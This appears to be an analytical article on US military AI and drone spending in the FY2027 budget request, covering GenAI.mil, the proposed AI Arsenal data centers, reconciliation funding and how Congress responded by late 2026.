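In July 2025 the CDAO awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling" (CDAO, 2025). The ceilings total $800 million, or $600 million without Anthropic, which the department has since excluded. The announcement doesn't specify how much the department had committed to spend. It describes the work as developing AI agents for "a variety of mission areas", so the contracts may not pay for everyday use of GenAI.mil.

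The value of the May 2026 agreements is still undisclosed. The agreements might overlap with the earlier contracts, because Google, OpenAI and the company behind Grok are in both groups. Adding the values of the two groups could therefore count the same work twice.

### The missing price of GenAI.mil

*Department of War*, the Pentagon chapter of the president's 2027 budget, promises "continued support for the GenAI.mil platform" but gives no sum. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, also listed the platform without a figure in its April review of the first budget documents. The money may be inside a larger budget line for the CDAO or the services. It may also come from several places, since the CDAO was already supplying AI models through Advana, Maven and the Army's chatbot workspace in July 2025.

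Without a price, nobody outside the department can compare what GenAI.mil costs with what it saves. If the platform cost $600 million, the combined ceiling of the three remaining contracts, that would be about $350 for each of the 1.7 million people who have tried it. If an hour of their time costs the department $50, they would have to save an average of about seven hours each for the platform to pay for itself. Regular users could plausibly save that much in a few weeks, but someone who tried the chatbot once would not. The real cost could be well above or below $600 million.

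### The request for AI computing

The largest AI item in the 2027 request is the AI Arsenal, at $29.5 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) describe it as hardened data centers at several sites, plus the first chips and AI supercomputers for them. The buildings would meet the standard for handling the most sensitive intelligence, so the AI Arsenal would probably benefit the classified networks more than GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified data.

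The department says it buys computing power in "scattered clusters" of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Separate purchases waste money if one office's chips sit idle while another office has a queue. A shared system could move the work to the idle chips, and a single large buyer can negotiate better prices. An official told DefenseScoop that the AI Arsenal would support AI across the federal government, as well as the military. DefenseScoop also asked about the timeline, but *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives no completion date.

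The department has made a separate request of $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that this request has its own line in the department's list of purchases, with no funding in either of the two previous years. The $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal is in a different line, for major equipment bought by the Office of the Secretary, so the two requests total $33.7 billion.

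Both are almost certainly part of the $46 billion that the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". The overview describes the same plan to replace scattered GPU clusters. The law firm Greenberg Traurig combines the two names in *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, calling the $46 billion a multi-year investment in a "sovereign AI arsenal". Adding the AI Arsenal to the $46 billion would therefore count it twice. The remaining $12.3 billion is presumably in other accounts, such as research or operations.

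The overview includes some facilities that contractors would own and run, although "sovereign" suggests that the government would own everything. The plan also includes regional computing centers in the US and abroad, some next to combatant commands, and computers in shipping containers that could travel with troops.

The overview also requests an extra $500 million for Hegseth's seven Pace-Setting Projects. GenAI.mil is one of the seven and could receive a share, but the description mentions only cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. A further $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence", and the details are classified.

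### The drone money

The largest single sum is $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for drones and other autonomous systems. Very little of it would buy chatbots or similar tools. The sum is not the price of the May agreements with AI companies, although press reports have linked it to them.

The department's overview lists $53.6 billion of the total under the name Drone Dominance:

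| What the money would pay for | Request |
| --- | --- |
| Buying drones for use in the air, on land and at sea | $16.9 billion |
| Defending more than 250 sites, and troops, against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying and moving the drones during a war | $13.5 billion |
| Software and controls that let drones work together | $4.5 billion |
| Training, exercises and staff | $4.3 billion |

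Only the $4.5 billion for software and controls, about 8% of the total, is mainly for AI. The drones also contain software, and some may use AI to navigate or recognize targets. But a supplier like OpenAI, which provides its models to the department only through the cloud, would have little to sell in most of these categories.

### Why the kind of money matters

Congress normally funds the military through yearly appropriations bills. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so the two parties usually have to agree. Reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, requires only a simple majority. Republicans used it in July 2025 to give the military about $152 billion on top of its regular budget.

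In its 2027 request, the department assumed that Congress would again provide money through reconciliation. It requested $1.1 trillion in regular funding and $350 billion through reconciliation. The reconciliation request included all the money for the AI Arsenal and all $4.2 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure. Only about $1 billion of the $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare was in the regular budget.

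Jules Hurst, then the department's acting comptroller, said in April that reconciliation was for "things that were kind of a one-time plus up". Reconciliation also gave the department more flexibility over when to commit the money, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is a reasonable way to pay for a building, since the department builds it only once and may not know exactly when construction will start.

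The argument is weaker for the equipment inside the building. AI chips age quickly, and the department would have to pay for electricity, repairs and staff every year. The budget line that includes the AI Arsenal has between $135 million and $438 million a year planned for 2028 to 2031, which is also meant to cover several other programs. The running costs could come from another account, but this line has far too little to replace $29.5 billion worth of equipment.

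Reconciliation money also works badly with stopgap bills, which Congress passes when it can't agree on a full budget in time. Stopgaps continue the previous year's regular funding but don't renew reconciliation money. The Senate Appropriations Committee raised this objection in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It also complained that the department had obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it.

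The complaint about slow spending is now out of date. By the start of October, the department had obligated $142 billion, more than 90% of the total, according to Newsroom America's summary of Breaking Defense's reporting. But if the committee's figure is right, the department obligated almost as much in a few months as in the whole year before. It was hurrying to beat a deadline, after which an automatic 8.3% cut would apply to whatever was left. Spending at that pace would be riskier for a new network of data centers than for missiles the military has bought many times before.

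### What Congress did with the request

Doubts about the $350 billion surfaced early. In April, Representative Ken Calvert, the California Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, told Air Force officials that he would put their priorities in the regular budget or in an emergency request. In June, senators on the Appropriations Committee played down the chances of another defense reconciliation bill (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill*). Defense experts expected the Pentagon to be drawing up backup plans, which would force a choice between expensive weapons and cheap drones (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*).

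By August, three of the four main defense committees in Congress had written their bills. All three accepted the $1.1 trillion in regular funding but included none of the $350 billion. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) lists the autonomous warfare money and the equipment line that includes the AI Arsenal among the largest losses. Republicans were discussing a smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions used in the war with Iran.

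In the regular budget, House appropriators and the Senate Armed Services Committee each cut nearly $1 billion from department-wide research accounts, while the House Armed Services Committee added $558 million. Those accounts probably include some AI work, but the totals don't show whether AI funding rose or fell.

At the start of September, Congress passed a stopgap that froze spending at existing levels until 11 December (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). The AI Arsenal and the sovereign AI line had no money in 2026, so they get none under the stopgap.

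Hegseth appealed again on 14 October, telling the Army's main annual conference that the Pentagon needed about $50 billion in reconciliation money for drones and robots, which he called a one-time investment. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion in the 2027 request, but the department's overview lists the whole $53.6 billion as reconciliation money for the same purpose. Hegseth was most likely asking for roughly the same money again, so the two sums shouldn't be added. He doesn't appear to have made a similar public appeal for the AI Arsenal.

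Three weeks later, Democrats won the House and the Senate in the midterm elections, Forecast International reported. Once the new Congress meets in January, Republicans can't pass a reconciliation bill on their own. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said in November that Congress was "out of time" to decide on reconciliation, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

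### The Senate's alternative

On 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own defense bill. Senator Mitch McConnell, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the defense subcommittee, said that deterring America's adversaries was a project "bigger than one-time surges of cash". The bill uses regular funding for nearly $69 billion that the administration wanted to provide through reconciliation.

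Most of that money is for weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill, lists $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense system and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. The bill also adds $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 5% of what the department requested, and spreads that $3 billion across the services.

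The drone money is the closest thing to an AI item in the main highlights. The passages on munitions, missile defense, aircraft, drones and ships mention neither AI computing nor GenAI.mil. The bill may still contain smaller sums for AI, but it has little room for a large one. If the four items above all count toward the $69 billion, only about $10 billion is left for everything else. Even all of that would cover only about a third of the AI Arsenal request.

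The bill is not law. Its text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is marked as a draft for the committee's own use. The House and Senate would still have to agree on a final version, and the president would have to sign it.

Going into the weekend of 5–6 December, negotiators had no deal on what would follow the stopgap. At a conference in California that weekend, Trump again called for a $1.5 trillion defense budget, according to Cohen (2026) in *BGOV Budget*. Officials there had in mind a smaller increase for munitions, and Hurst put that need at $45 billion. Newsroom America reported that the White House was also seeking exceptions in the next stopgap for Golden Dome and a new battleship. Neither account includes AI computing among the priorities.

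| Item | Sum | Kind of figure | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Up to $200 million each | Contract ceiling | Anthropic shut out |
| May agreements with eight companies | Undisclosed | Agreements | No value published |
| GenAI.mil | No figure | Promise of support in the president's budget | Running, cost unknown |
| AI Arsenal | $29.5 billion | Request, all through reconciliation | Not funded |
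| Sovereign AI infrastructure line | $4.2 billion | Request, all through reconciliation | Not funded |
| Extra money for the Pace-Setting Projects | $500 million | Request, all through reconciliation | Not funded |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | Request, about 98% through reconciliation | Senate draft adds $3 billion |

### Whether the strategy has the money it assumes

In July, Adam Lackey argued that the White House had ordered the military to adopt AI quickly without paying for it. He works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to combatant commands. He discloses that the company would benefit from the funding he wants, which is a reason to check his argument, but most of it rests on public budget facts.

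*The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) points out that commands pay for most of their software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which also cover training, fuel and repairs. The war with Iran had drained these accounts. By May the department put the war's cost at $29 billion, a figure it called incomplete. The head of the Navy said he was already cutting exercises and flight hours. A commander short of these funds may have to cut training to buy a new AI tool.

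On 24 June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $67.1 billion for defense. Lackey found no line item in the request for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", listed without details. He wants Congress to add a line item specifically for AI software.

The department doesn't appear to have answered Lackey directly. It generally holds that reconciliation suits large one-time investments, and the president's budget calls its AI spending "historic". That spending is what the administration requested, though. Lackey's complaint is about what commands can spend now, and a data center that might open in a few years doesn't help a headquarters renew a software license this winter.

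Lackey's case for a dedicated budget line is weaker. The emergency request included $17.3 billion for operating costs, which would have eased the pressure on the accounts that pay for software. Commanders could then have chosen between AI and other needs themselves. A protected line would guarantee sales for companies like Onebrief even when a unit needed spare parts more.

The department can also spread basic AI tools without the reconciliation money. GenAI.mil reached 1.7 million users and added two suppliers while the $350 billion was stalled. The shortage therefore threatens the new data centers and drone fleets much more than the chatbots people already use.

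The department also chose this risk. The regular budget that the committees accepted in August is about $242 billion larger than the 2026 base budget. The department could have put at least the first stage of the AI Arsenal in that regular budget, as Calvert advised doing with any priority. It would have had to cut something else, but the project would not have depended entirely on a bill that leading Republicans doubted could pass.

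### The shortage of computing capacity

More money would not immediately solve the computing problem. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity," Stanley said in September, as quoted by Harper. The shortage extends across the industry, so the department is competing with companies for chips and data centers.

Ordinary software costs little more to run when another person uses it, but a language model does a large amount of calculation, called inference, for every answer, so its cost grows with use. Agents make that cost grow faster because they may call on the model dozens of times for a single request, such as comparing 20 reports, checking the figures and drafting a memo. A chatbot asked to summarize one report may need only one answer from the model.

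Hegseth wants three million people to use AI as much as possible and judges projects partly by their usage, but each additional use takes up scarce computing power. A team that runs every memo through the most powerful model available would look successful by that measure while slowing the service for an analyst with an urgent question.

Matching the model to the job, as Stanley wants, would lower costs even if the AI Arsenal were fully funded, and the department can do it without waiting for Congress. A small model can correct grammar or fill in a form, leaving the large ones free for difficult analysis. This approach conflicts somewhat with Hegseth's demand for the newest models everywhere, since the newest flagship is often the most expensive to run.

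Smaller models won't be enough if use keeps growing, especially on the classified networks. If the AI Arsenal remains unfunded, the department will probably have to rent more secure computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Renting is quicker than building and makes the companies responsible for replacing aging chips. It also spreads the cost over many years, and those payments would have to come from the regular budget.
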